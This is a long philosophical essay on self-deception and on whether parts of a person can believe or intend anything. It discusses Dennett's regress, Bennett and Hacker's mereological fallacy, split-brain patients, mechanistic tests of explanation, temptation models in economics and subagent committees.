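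The post contrasts two kinds of mistake. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and forgets to carry the one gets 161. The error serves no purpose, and she will correct it as soon as anyone points it out. But a father who means to talk calmly with his teenage son may instead "lose control" and threaten him, and he is likely to do so just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. Ruth's mistakes are more like the father's, because they all favour Danny and correcting one doesn't prevent the next. By this standard, something in Ruth intends to mislead her, so her self-deception does have a deceiver.

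A commenter, Viliam, objected that we could then say that a man has white skin because he intends to get more vitamin D from the sun. Another, Said Achmiz, replied that we should speak of algorithmic intent only where it makes sense to take Dennett's intentional stance, predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The stance doesn't help us predict the colour of anyone's skin. A third commenter, gjm, thought the post hadn't shown that the broader meaning is more useful, especially as we mostly discuss human intentions.

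Achmiz's reply deals with the skin example, but Ruth is a harder case. Zack_M_Davis mentions a test that might help, which is whether a system recovers when someone disturbs it. A woman sorting books will sort them again if someone shuffles them while she is out of the room, but a typical sorting program won't detect the change. Suppose Ruth sees film of Danny stealing from a shop and believes for a week that he is a thief, then decides that the boy in the film only looks like him. Her old belief has recovered, so she passes the test. But Mele can explain this too, because Ruth still wants Danny to be honest, and this desire can bias how she remembers the film. Both accounts allow for the same behaviour, so "she has an algorithmic intent to believe in Danny" may add very little to "her desire biases her thinking".

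Even if we accept the broader meaning, Sartre's paradox doesn't return. One of the post's examples of deception is a predatory firefly that imitates another species' mating signal to lure its prey. Most biologists would probably agree that this is deceptive, but the firefly doesn't have to know a truth and hide it. If Ruth's bias deceives her only in the way the firefly deceives its prey, nothing in her has to know that Danny took the money.

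## Can a part of a person believe or intend anything?

Freud's censor, as Sartre describes it, knows about a wish, and Pears's sub-system pursues an aim. Both theories credit a part of a person with states that we normally ascribe to the whole person. Some philosophers think this is harmless and often true, while others think it makes no sense because only a whole person can have such states.

Drayson separates the regress from this worry, which is whether words like "believe" apply to parts at all. A theorist could avoid one problem and still have the other.

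### A team of less able parts

Dennett's answer to the regress builds on a point that, according to Drayson, the psychologist Fred Attneave made in 1961. An inner agent is useless as an explanation only if it has the same ability we want to explain, so several agents who can each do less than the whole person may still explain something. Dennett adds that each of them must in turn consist of still less able agents, until they are simple enough for a machine to do their work. He compares using a mental word for a part to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay.

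Suppose Joan works at a station enquiry desk. At ten past two a traveller asks her when the next train to York leaves, and she says five past three. We want to know how she does it.

1. At the first level there is only Joan, who understands the question and knows the answer.

2. At the second level there are three parts. A listener picks out the name of the town, a finder turns to that town's page in a timetable, and a chooser takes the first train that hasn't left yet. None of them could answer the traveller alone. The chooser doesn't even need to know what a train is, because it only ever receives numbers.

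3. At the third level, the chooser consists of a part that subtracts and a part that checks whether the result is below zero. The York page lists 1305, 1405 and 1505, and the time is 1410. Treating these as plain numbers, the differences are −105, −5 and 95. The first two are below zero, so the chooser passes over them and sends on 1505.

A few gears can subtract, and a lever can register which side of zero a wheel has stopped on. We first said that Joan "knows" something, then that a part of her "chooses", and now we describe only gears and a lever. We would have to explain the listener and the finder in the same way, but a machine can also match letters against a list of towns.

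The loan is now repaid, but it was small, since Joan would also understand "Can I still get to York in time for dinner?" and her three parts would not. In Dennett's own, more ambitious example, a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the task into recognising questions, telling subjects from predicates, and ignoring irrelevant readings of a sentence. The last of these may be nearly as hard as the original task, since one often has to understand a sentence to see which readings are irrelevant. Chatbots now answer both of the traveller's questions, but their designers didn't achieve this by dividing up the task in this way. So Dennett has shown that explaining intelligence by parts need not lead to a regress, but a theorist still has to divide up each ability.

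Freud's defenders could keep the clever censor by treating it as a team like this, provided that no member understands the wish. But they would have to say which parts make up the team and what each one can't do.

### The charge of nonsense

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think the mistake comes before any regress begins. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accused much of neuroscience of a "mereological fallacy", which is to ascribe to a part something that can intelligibly be ascribed only to the whole. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) They defended the charge against Dennett and another American philosopher, John Searle, in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), which compares the brain with an aeroplane's engines. The aeroplane flies and its engines don't, although nothing about flying is mysterious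 or non-mechanical. In the same way, they argue, a woman thinks and her brain doesn't. They regard it as nonsense to say either that her brain thinks or that it fails to think.

Bennett and Hacker base this on Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. They take this to be a point about what gives such words their meaning. Suppose a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa, toddles over to look for it, and is puzzled when it isn't there. Behaviour like this entitles us to say that she thought the cat was under the sofa. Nothing comparable could count for or against the claim that her prefrontal cortex thought so too, because a piece of cortex can't toddle over and look.

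Bennett and Hacker treat knowledge similarly. To know something is to be able to do things such as answer a question or avoid a hole in the road. The brain makes these abilities possible, but it doesn't have them. It also doesn't contain information in the way a book does. We can learn a tree's age from its trunk, though nobody has written the age there in code.

They allow that some mental words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. So there is no general rule against ascribing mental states to parts, and they have to argue the case word by word. New uses of a word can also catch on. They accept that we could start calling a brain conscious whenever its owner is, but they see nothing to gain by it.

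If they are right, the sentence "the censor knows about the wish" is neither true nor false. Sartre would then have granted Freud too much by asking how the censor could hide what it knows, since the question presupposes that a censor can know things.

### Weaker senses, and literal ones

Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has a belief in the full sense. But he thinks parts of brains do things so much like guessing and deciding that we may stretch those words to cover them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she really understands what a doctor is. Likewise, he says, part of a man's brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead of him.

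Bennett and Hacker think the comparison between a child and a part of the brain is hopeless. A child who is asked where the doctor is can point to her father's office, but no part of her brain can point at anything. They say a brain is at least as much like an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether a part of the brain that sort of believes there is a door has a reason to do something, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

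The joke about oceans is unfair, because treating brains as seas hasn't taught anyone much about them. The question about what follows is better. If Joan believes that her train leaves at 15:05 and wants to catch it, we expect to find her on the platform. When a theorist weakens "believe", we no longer know which such expectations to keep. This is easy to settle for the parts in Joan's head, because "the chooser chooses" means only that it sends on the first number that isn't below the present time. But Pears's sub-system is supposed to know why Agnes trusts her husband, and Pears doesn't tell us how much of the ordinary meaning of "know" to drop.

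Searle replies that Bennett and Hacker confuse the rules for using words with the things the words are about, according to Sage's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a 2007 review of the book that collects the debate. We may need behaviour to tell whether someone is in pain, but the pain isn't the behaviour. Bennett and Hacker accept that an animal can be conscious without showing it, and insist only that it must be the kind of thing that could show it. Searle is right to separate our evidence for a mental state from the state itself, but this doesn't tell us whose state it is. All of them agree that people need brains to think, so the dispute is narrower on this point than its tone suggests.

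Carrie Figdor goes further than either of them in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that when biologists write that neurons prefer something, or that fruit flies decide, they mean it literally and may well be right. Her argument relies on mathematical models that psychologists devised for people and biologists then found to fit other things. In one model of deciding, evidence for two options arrives in small, noisy steps. Each step moves a running total up or down, and a decision occurs when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. The model predicts that decisions will be slower and less accurate when the evidence is weak. This is true of people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving and of flies choosing between two strengths of a smell. Figdor concludes that we have learned from the model what deciding is, and that we were wrong to think only people and similar animals did it.

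Words do change in this way. "Acid" once meant something sour, and chemists now apply it to substances that nobody would taste. Bennett and Hacker would reply that biologists have only given an old word a second meaning. But this dispute may not matter for explaining self-deception, because a part could literally decide without having everything we expect of a person who decides. A group of neurons might count as deciding because it adds up signals until they reach a limit. It can do this without understanding what the signals are about, whereas the clever censor has to understand a great deal.

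### Do only whole people have reasons?

Hornsby has a different objection to the idea that parts of a person have beliefs. She thinks we can't restate a person's reasons in terms of what happens inside that person, which her example of the bus to Westminster was meant to show. Explaining an action by reasons shows that it was sensible, given what the person thought and wanted, and Hornsby holds that only a person can be understood this way. She doesn't think this is just because a brain is smaller than a person. A gas is larger than its molecules, but we don't explain the behaviour of either by reasons.

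If so, Pears's sub-system can't hide anything from Agnes for a reason, because only Agnes has reasons. But the argument seems to assume what a defender of Pears would deny. He thinks some of what Agnes does makes sense in light of an aim that she wouldn't recognise as hers. Hornsby can reply that the aim is still Agnes's, or that it isn't an aim at all. But to rule out a second set of reasons inside Agnes, Hornsby would have to show that the pattern Pears describes can't occur, and whether it can looks like something we have to find out.

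Hornsby presents her view as the one Dennett held in 1969. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference in Utrecht, argues that the early Dennett supports her in some places and her opponents in others. He did say that we leave the subject of pain behind when we turn to nerves. But he also wrote that a consideration is someone's real reason for acting only if an event with that content is among the information-processing events that cause the action, which puts reasons inside the brain. And he proposed splitting the word "aware" into two technical terms that still describe whole people but whose use depends on facts about their parts. The abstract concludes that there are several legitimate ways of relating the two kinds of explanation. This seems a fair reading of Dennett, but we still have to choose between them.

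In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Robert Rupert argues that there is no personal level, in the sense of a separate layer of reality or a separate vocabulary that is useful for explaining behaviour. The models scientists build are often mixed. To explain why Ruth still trusts her son, for instance, a model might combine her wish that he were honest, her memory of the wallet he handed in, and the speed at which her attention moves away from anything alarming. Philosophers would assign the first two to the person and the third to a part, but Rupert thinks this sorting adds nothing to the model. He doesn't deny that there are beliefs and desires. Solids behave differently from gases, he says, but nobody concludes that nature has a solid level and a gaseous level. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he adds that we should also stop looking for the self at a personal level.

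He concedes that his argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't care how scientists build models, and Hornsby is probably such a person, at least where reasons are concerned. On his view, a belief is one cause among others in a model of how a person behaves, so we can stop asking whether it belongs to her or to a part of her. But people who accuse each other of self-deception do care about that, just as Agnes's friends care whether *she* is hiding something.

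Philosophers don't even agree on how to define the distinction that Rupert wants to abolish. Drayson proposed that personal explanations cite earlier events in a person's life, while sub-personal ones cite the person's parts. Dänzer (2023) offers counterexamples to both halves in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*. In the first, Paul can recognise flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This explanation is about Paul, but his knowledge doesn't have to come before his ability. In the second, some psychologists cite a series of earlier events in several subsystems to explain how a hearer works out what a speaker meant, but none of these is an event in the hearer's life as he would describe it.

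Dänzer prefers to start from single statements. A statement is personal if it is plainly about someone's mental events or intentional actions, and sub-personal if it is plainly about someone's parts or internal organisation. "Plainly" means that anyone who fully understood the statement would see this. "Paul believes that snow is white" therefore counts as personal even if philosophical argument later shows that a belief is a state of some subsystem. Dänzer intends the definition to be acceptable to both Hornsby and her opponents before they start arguing.

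In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall asks instead what makes some of the states in my head *mine*. The visual system treats light as coming from above, which lets it tell a bump from a hollow. I may also believe that light usually comes from above, but that is a separate state, because in some illusions the visual system conflicts with what I believe. Beliefs, pains, moods, skills and character traits all count as mine, but they aren't all conscious, and it is hard to see what else they might have in common. Westfall answers that they are the kinds of state we use in everyday life to understand one another, and that nothing deeper unites them. A culture that didn't explain people by their beliefs might therefore count different states as a person's own.

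These definitions give different results for the sentence "the censor knows about the wish". It is at least partly sub-personal by Dänzer's test, because it is about a part, but it seems to be personal by Westfall's, since knowing is one of the kinds we use in everyday life. Westfall's result fits Sartre's complaint that the censor is just another person, though it may look like a flaw in the definition. We can't tell from either definition whether such a sentence could be true. Jurjako and Wilkinson have since offered a pragmatist account in *The personal and the subpersonal* (2025), so the question of definition is still open.

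### Two halves of a brain

The best evidence that a part of a person can believe something comes from a few people with severe epilepsy. To stop their seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. An experimenter can send a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move.

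Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a teenager known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

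The shovel matched the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled speech had been shown only the claw, so it had to explain a choice without information about what caused it. The answer was false but, as far as anyone could tell, sincere. P.S. wasn't lying even by Sartre's strict standard, because whatever produced the answer had no access to the truth.

P.S. could also spell out answers with his left hand, which was unusual. When the experimenters asked what job he wanted and showed the key word only to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race". He said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. This is some evidence of separate wishes as well as separate information.

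Bennett and Hacker said that no part of a brain can point at things or answer questions as a child does, but something very like that happens here. They can still insist that P.S. did the pointing, and that he could show with his left hand what he couldn't put into words. This describes the shovel case well. It becomes awkward when there are more answers to describe, because we have to say that P.S. wants to be a racing driver when he uses one hand and a draughtsman when he speaks. It is then simpler to say which hemisphere has which wish, though I would not call the alternative nonsense.

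Later experiments on two patients, reported by Pinto and colleagues in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), complicate this. If each hemisphere had its own mind, the patients should have been able to report things on the left only with the left hand, and things on the right only with the right hand or in words. Instead, they could report with either hand or in words whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where. They also identified it much better than chance. Yet they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves a single conscious person.

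Volz and colleagues doubted this in *Unifying control over the body* (2018), replying that one hemisphere may cue the other through the body. In an early experiment, a patient had to name a colour shown only to his right hemisphere. He guessed wrongly, frowned, shook his head and corrected himself. His right hemisphere had presumably registered the spoken mistake, and his left hemisphere could detect the frown. Information can also pass between the hemispheres through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over both sides of the body. In *Split-Brain: What We Know Now and Why This is Important for Understanding Consciousness* (2020), de Haan and colleagues, including both Pinto and Volz, agreed that the evidence couldn't yet settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two.

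The physical boundary is easier to study. Santander and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), scanned patients' brains at rest. In patients whose corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres, had been cut completely, activity in the hemispheres was no longer well coordinated. In a patient who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back, coordination looked close to normal. So quite a small connection seems to be enough to keep the hemispheres coordinated.

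In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person, even though each hemisphere supports its own thinker with its own experiences, beliefs and intentions. Each thinker takes itself to be the whole human being and, when it thinks "I", doesn't distinguish itself from the other. Anyone who thinks Pinto's results show a single mind will reject the claim that there are two thinkers, but Schechter at least explains why P.S. could disagree with himself about a career and still be one person.

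If she is right, a part of a person can believe and intend things. But that part is half a brain, with its own eyesight and memory and control of a hand. It can do nearly as much as the whole, so it can't help explain believing in Dennett's way, by parts that can do less. Although the right hemisphere's belief about the snow explains why P.S. chose the shovel, it doesn't explain how anything can have a belief.

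The case also helps Freud and Pears less than it might seem to. Gazzaniga and LeDoux chose which picture each hemisphere received, so they knew what each had received before P.S. pointed at anything. They could have swapped the pictures and predicted that his hands would swap choices. A doctor whose patient changes the subject has only his behaviour to go on. She can't give the information to one part of him and withhold it from the rest, since his hemispheres are still connected and there is no known barrier to keep it in one place.

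Even if one hemisphere knew something the speaking one didn't, it would be a poor model for a censor, because a censor withholds what it knows. P.S.'s right hemisphere didn't report the snow because it couldn't speak, and it pointed to the answer as soon as it had a hand free.

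## What shows that a story about parts explains more than the whole's intentions did?

The story about P.S.'s hemispheres has much better support than any story about a censor. But the objection that the censor only redescribes the patient's behaviour isn't enough to rule it out as an explanation, because some redescriptions explain.

### Redescriptions that name a cause

This point comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time denied that people's reasons cause their actions. They argued that when we learn a driver raised his arm to signal, we get a better description of what he did, but we don't find a separate event that caused it.

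Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but replied that we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. If we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury and also say what produced it. The word "burned" commits us to there having been something hot, while attributing a "dormitive virtue" to opium makes no comparable commitment.

Davidson thought we need causes to explain actions because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In his example, someone poisoning Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, and she may be wrong about which one made her do it. Similarly, the patient may dread the truth but have changed the subject this time because he really did remember an errand.

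So "he is avoiding it" can already be a causal explanation, if his dread made him change the subject. Someone who explains the behaviour by a part has to do more than name a cause, because the friend who said "he is avoiding it" has already done that.

Davidson also considers a substance that dissolves when put in water. Saying that it dissolved because it was water-soluble explains a little, but we define solubility by this one test. Its crystal structure would explain more, if experiments had shown that things with this structure dissolve. Davidson thinks desires explain more than solubility does, because a person's feelings and other actions are also signs of a desire, and people usually know what they want without evidence. The doctor's "blocking mechanism" is more like solubility, since her only sign of it is the blocking.

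An explanation can be correct without providing a law that predicts other cases. Someone who saw a rock break a window can be certain that it did, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A doctor might likewise know why a patient changed the subject on Tuesday and have no idea whether the patient will do it again on Friday.

Together with later work on explanation in biology and psychology, this suggests four tests for a story about parts:

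- **Simpler parts.** Are the parts' abilities simpler than the ability they are supposed to explain, and different in kind from it?
- **Intervention.** Does changing the part change what the whole does, and does the part change when somebody sets off that behaviour?
- **Independent evidence.** Can anyone tell that the part is there, and what it is doing, without relying on the behaviour it explains?
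- **New predictions.** Does the story lead us to expect anything that the person's intentions didn't?

A story can pass the test of simpler parts and still be false, because passing shows only that the story would explain the behaviour if it were true.

### Simpler parts

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins asked when it is worth explaining an ability of a whole by the abilities of its parts. One of his examples is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine does one task and the tasks happen in the right order. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake from a recipe if none of the instructions needs special skill.

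Cummins contrasts these with a deliberately trivial analysis. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own continuous sound, and the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The heart gives the noise its throb, and the noise speeds up when the heart does. This is all presumably true, but it explains a noise by other noises, and there is hardly anything to say about how they are organised.

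Cummins concludes that explaining a whole's ability by the abilities of its parts is more interesting the less sophisticated the parts' abilities are, the more they differ in type from the whole's ability, and the more complex the parts' organisation is. These tend to go together, because the less the parts can do, the more their organisation has to account for. He admits that good analyses differ from trivial ones only in degree.

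By this standard, Pears's account of Agnes is close to the circulatory noise. In his account, she deceives herself because one part of her deceives the rest, and the organisation consists of little more than a deceiver and a victim. The filter with an anxiety score does much better because it only averages numbers and compares them with 6, which is very different from hiding a wish. But it couldn't produce the invented dreams or the foresight. The parts have to be simple and together produce the ability we set out to explain.

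The story of Joan's listener, finder and chooser does well here too, but that doesn't show that it's true of her. Perhaps she just remembers that trains to York leave at five past the hour, without going through a list. We could find out by timing her. If a chooser in her passes over every train that has already left, she should take longer to answer a question at ten at night than the same question at seven in the morning. If she answers equally quickly all day, the story is probably wrong, however simple its parts are.

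### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test he called mutual manipulability. He held that we have shown a part to belong to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour also changes what the part does.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate this with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. To test whether a touch-sensitive neuron is part of how the worm does this, we can disable the neuron, touch the worm's head and see whether it still backs up. We can also stimulate the neuron without touching the head and see whether the worm backs up. And we can touch the head and record whether the neuron fires. If the neuron fires whenever the worm backs up, but disabling or stimulating it makes no difference,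 it probably isn't part of what makes the worm back up.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that the second half of Craver's test is incoherent as he first stated it. Craver had borrowed his idea of a change from the philosopher James Woodward, who says that to find out whether one thing affects another, we must change the first without affecting the second by any other route. To test whether a barometer's needle brings on storms, for example, we have to push the needle with a finger. We can't lower the air pressure, because that affects the needle and the weather separately.

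Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. To apply Craver's test, we would have to change the folding and see whether this changes the cells, without affecting the cells by any other route. But the folding can't change unless something in the cells changes too, so touching the plant affects both. An intervention that affects two things at once in this way is called fat-handed.

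Craver's test, taken strictly, would then imply that no mechanism has any parts. Woodward later loosened his definition to allow for such cases, but Baumgartner and Gebharter think the looser version makes the parts and the whole count as causes of each other, which most people in this debate deny. If we rule that out by requiring effects to come later than their causes, the experiments no longer show what Craver wanted them to show. The folding and the potassium might go together only because touching the plant causes both, as falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm.

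Their own remedy is to keep looking for a way to change the folding without affecting the cells. If the two were separate effects of one cause, we would expect someone to find a way eventually, just as anyone can push a barometer's needle without changing the weather. If every known way of changing the folding also affects the cells, the best explanation is that what the cells do makes up the folding. This conclusion is always open to revision, because the next experiment might change one without the other. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a whole and its parts are related without one causing the other.

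Craver and his co-authors reply that experimenters touch the worm's head to start the process, record from the neuron in the middle, and watch for the movement at the end. They never change the worm's backing up as a whole and then look for an effect on the neuron, as the objection supposes. Each step is ordinary causation between separate events. If the touch makes the neuron fire, the firing makes the worm back up, and disabling the neuron prevents this, then the neuron lies causally between the start and the finish, which on their view is what makes it part of the mechanism.

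They add that the part must do the same sort of thing, to a similar degree, in all the experiments. Brushing a worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and overstimulating that neuron can kill it. Someone who combined these two findings might conclude that brushing the head kills the neuron by making it fire, although brushing never kills it.

Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new account is faithful to the old one. Craver had set out to describe a non-causal relation between parts and wholes, and if a part is just a causal step between a start and a finish, it is hard to see what is left of that relation. This is a fair complaint about the metaphysics, but it matters less for telling explanations from redescriptions, because both sides think we learn something from experiments on the parts that we don't learn from watching the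 whole. They disagree about which relation the experiments reveal.

Something can fail the intervention test and still be a part. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually makes up for it. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, is part of how the bicycle works, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by changing the bracket. Davidson could say that the boundary in Carlos's mind is something like the bracket, a fixed structure rather than a moving part. But anyone can look at a bottom bracket, whereas Davidson offered his boundaries as conceptual aids.

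Interventions on people are also usually crude. A doctor could sedate a patient until he stopped changing the subject, but he would stop because he could hardly speak. Craver and his co-authors' matching condition rules out this experiment because nothing like heavy sedation happens to the patient in an ordinary session. Intervening on neural networks is easier because researchers can alter one component and run the network again.

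### When two selves add nothing

Economics has a case in which we can check exactly what a second self adds to an explanation. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of temptation in which people first choose a menu, then choose something from it. A diner may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad, because at one that also serves cake she would have to resist the cake.

The model gives each dish *x* two numbers. One is *u*(*x*), how good the dish would be for her if it were the only thing on offer, and the other is *v*(*x*), how tempting it is. A menu *A* is then worth

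max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*),

where she takes both maxima over the dishes on *A*. Suppose *u* is 10 for salad and 4 for cake, while *v* is 1 for salad and 5 for cake. If the menu has both, *u* + *v* is 11 for salad and 9 for cake, so she orders the salad. The most tempting dish has a *v* of 5, so the menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6.

In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published a model with two selves. An impulsive self cares only about the present, and a far-sighted self can restrain it at a cost. In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure that the impulsive self gives up. Left alone, the diner's impulsive self would take the cake, which it values at 5, over the salad, which it values at 1. Making it accept the salad therefore has a cost of 4. The far-sighted self values the salad at 10, so restraint leaves it with 10 − 4 = 6. It would get only 4 from the cake,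 so it restrains the impulsive self.

| Menu | One tempted diner | A far-sighted self and an impulsive one |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 11 − 1 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Cake only | 9 − 5 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Salad and cake | 11 − 5 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The numbers agree for every menu, whatever values we give *u* and *v*. The cost of getting the impulsive self to accept a dish *x* is max(*v*) − *v*(*x*), so the far-sighted self picks the dish with the highest value of

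*u*(*x*) − [max(*v*) − *v*(*x*)].

The term max(*v*) doesn't depend on the dish chosen, so we can move it outside the maximisation. This gives Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*).

The equivalence holds only if the cost of restraint is proportional to the temptation resisted (any constant factor can go into *v*), every menu has a best and a most tempting dish, and the far-sighted self knows this cost in advance. Fudenberg and Levine's full model covers many periods, and they describe its basic version as consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, the conditions a person's preferences must meet to fit the formula.

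Under one of these axioms, the diner must value a menu that combines two others no more than the better one and no less than the worse one, as 6 falls between 10 and 4. A diner who enjoyed having a choice, and valued the combined menu at 12, would refute both the one-self and two-selves models, so her preferences can't help us choose between them.

### What could separate the models?

One idea is that the cost of restraint rises faster than the temptation. Suppose the cost is the square of the temptation resisted, divided by 4. Resisting 4 still costs 4, so the choice between salad and cake alone doesn't change. Then the restaurant adds a sundae with a *u* of 0 and a *v* of 8. Salad means resisting 7, which costs 12.25 and leaves −2.25. Cake means resisting 3, which costs 2.25 and leaves 1.75. The sundae leaves 0. So the diner switches from salad to cake because of a sundae she doesn't order.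 With the original cost, salad would leave 3, cake 1 and the sundae 0, and she would stick with salad.

A waiter could observe this, and it would refute Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. It would show how the cost of resisting grows, but not that the diner has two selves, because a model with one self can include the same rising cost.

Fudenberg and Levine relaxed the axioms to account for a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which people memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those who had to remember seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those who had to remember two. In the original formula, the choice doesn't depend on how many digits a person is remembering. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that remembering and self-control draw on the same limited resources.

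That adds something, but a friend of the diner could say that she finds cake harder to resist when she is busy. To support two selves, or even two processes, we need evidence about the processes themselves. Samuel McClure and colleagues seemed to find some in 2004, when they scanned the brains of people choosing between sums of money at different delays. Some areas were more active when one of the sums was available immediately, while others were active whatever the delays. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in several of the areas that had responded more to immediate sums tracked how much a person valued a sum, whether it would come immediately or much later. This fits a single valuing process better than an impulsive self that cares only about immediate rewards.

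An intervention may be more informative. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area on the left side of people's prefrontal cortex. Afterwards people chose smaller immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often, but they valued the rewards much as before. If this holds up, it is good evidence that some process helps people act on their valuations and that researchers can disrupt it separately from the valuations themselves. It isn't evidence of a far-sighted self, because a process can help to hold back a choice without caring about the future. The explanation is better if it doesn't attribute that concern to the process.

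### Committees of subagents

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, gave a more general argument for dividing the mind in his 2019 LessWrong post "Why Subagents?". The argument concerns people whose preferences have gaps.

Suppose Maya has a flat in town. She turns down a swap for a cottage in the country, and also for a similar cottage with a garden. If she had started in the plain cottage, she would have turned down the flat but accepted the garden. She has no preference between the flat and the plain cottage, so she stays where she is. This is different from being indifferent between them, because then a garden would have been enough to make her swap.

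We can represent Maya as a committee of two subagents, each with a veto. One cares mostly about her journey to work and scores the flat 5, the plain cottage 1 and the cottage with a garden 2. The other cares mostly about quiet and scores them 1, 5 and 6. Both would swap the plain cottage for the one with a garden, but one of them would veto any swap between the flat and either cottage, which is how Maya behaves. Wentworth pointed out that nobody can lead such a committee through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, because each member would veto any swap that was bad for it. So people can have gaps in their preferences without being easy to exploit.

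But the committee isn't evidence of anything inside Maya, because mathematicians can construct one for anyone whose preferences have gaps but never go round in a circle. Each member is a complete ranking, and the members all agree about two options exactly when the person prefers one to the other. Usually, several different committees fit the same preferences. We could add a third member to Maya's, who puts the cottage with a garden first, the flat second and the plain cottage last, and she would make all the same choices. We therefore can't work out from her choices how many members there are. Without further evidence, "Maya is a committee" only restates that her preferences have gaps.

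Wentworth himself later criticised the idea, with David Lorell, in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They argue that members of a committee would often do better by making a deal in advance. Suppose Maya will get one of two offers, each equally likely. The first would raise the journey member's score by 5 and lower the quiet member's by 1, and the second would do the reverse. She refuses either offer if both members keep their vetoes, but if they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each can expect to gain (5 − 1)/2 = 2. So they should agree, and Maya will then act as if she were adding their scores. The flat gets 6, the plain cottage 6 and the cottage with a garden 8, so she moves to the country. Her preferences no longer have a gap, and she behaves like a single agent.

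The criticism makes the committee account more interesting because it supplies a prediction. If Maya contains subagents that can make binding deals, the gaps in her preferences should tend to close when she knows what offers to expect. Someone who says only that she has no preference between the flat and the cottage isn't committed to that prediction. If the gaps stay open, a defender can say that the subagents can't bind themselves, but he should then say what stops them, because otherwise he can fit the account to whatever Maya does.

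### The resisting patient

The "blocking mechanism" in the doctor's notes fails all four tests. She hasn't said what the mechanism can do apart from blocking, so we can't compare its abilities with the patient's. She doesn't know how to change it, her only evidence for it is the behaviour it explains, and she expects only that the behaviour will continue.

A censor that follows the conversation and wants to spare the patient is a slightly better explanation, because it leads us to expect that the patient will find new diversions when the old ones stop working. But we would expect the same if the patient were avoiding the truth himself, and the censor's abilities are hardly simpler than his.

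The second doctor's story, in which the patient changes the subject out of anxious habit, does better. Its parts are an alarm and a habit, both much simpler than avoiding the truth. She can also look for the alarm directly, by measuring how much his skin sweats while he listens to a recording of her questions and can't change the subject. If his skin reacts to the questions that make him change the subject in conversation, but hardly reacts to other embarrassing ones, she has some evidence of the alarm that doesn't depend on his changing the subject.

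She could intervene by calming him a little, by no more than his mood varies from week to week, and seeing whether he swerves less while still talking freely about everything else. Or she could try to create the habit by making a harmless topic unpleasant for him, with a loud noise whenever it came up. If he later began to lose his thread near that topic too, her story would have passed a hard test, though an ethics committee might not allow the experiment.

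She can also compare her story with his friend's by choosing her questions carefully.

| What the doctor does | If he is avoiding the truth | If it is an anxious habit |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a harmless question that sounds like a dangerous one | He answers once he sees that it is harmless | He changes the subject |
| Approaches the truth by a route she has never used | He changes the subject as soon as he sees where it leads | He answers until the truth is close |
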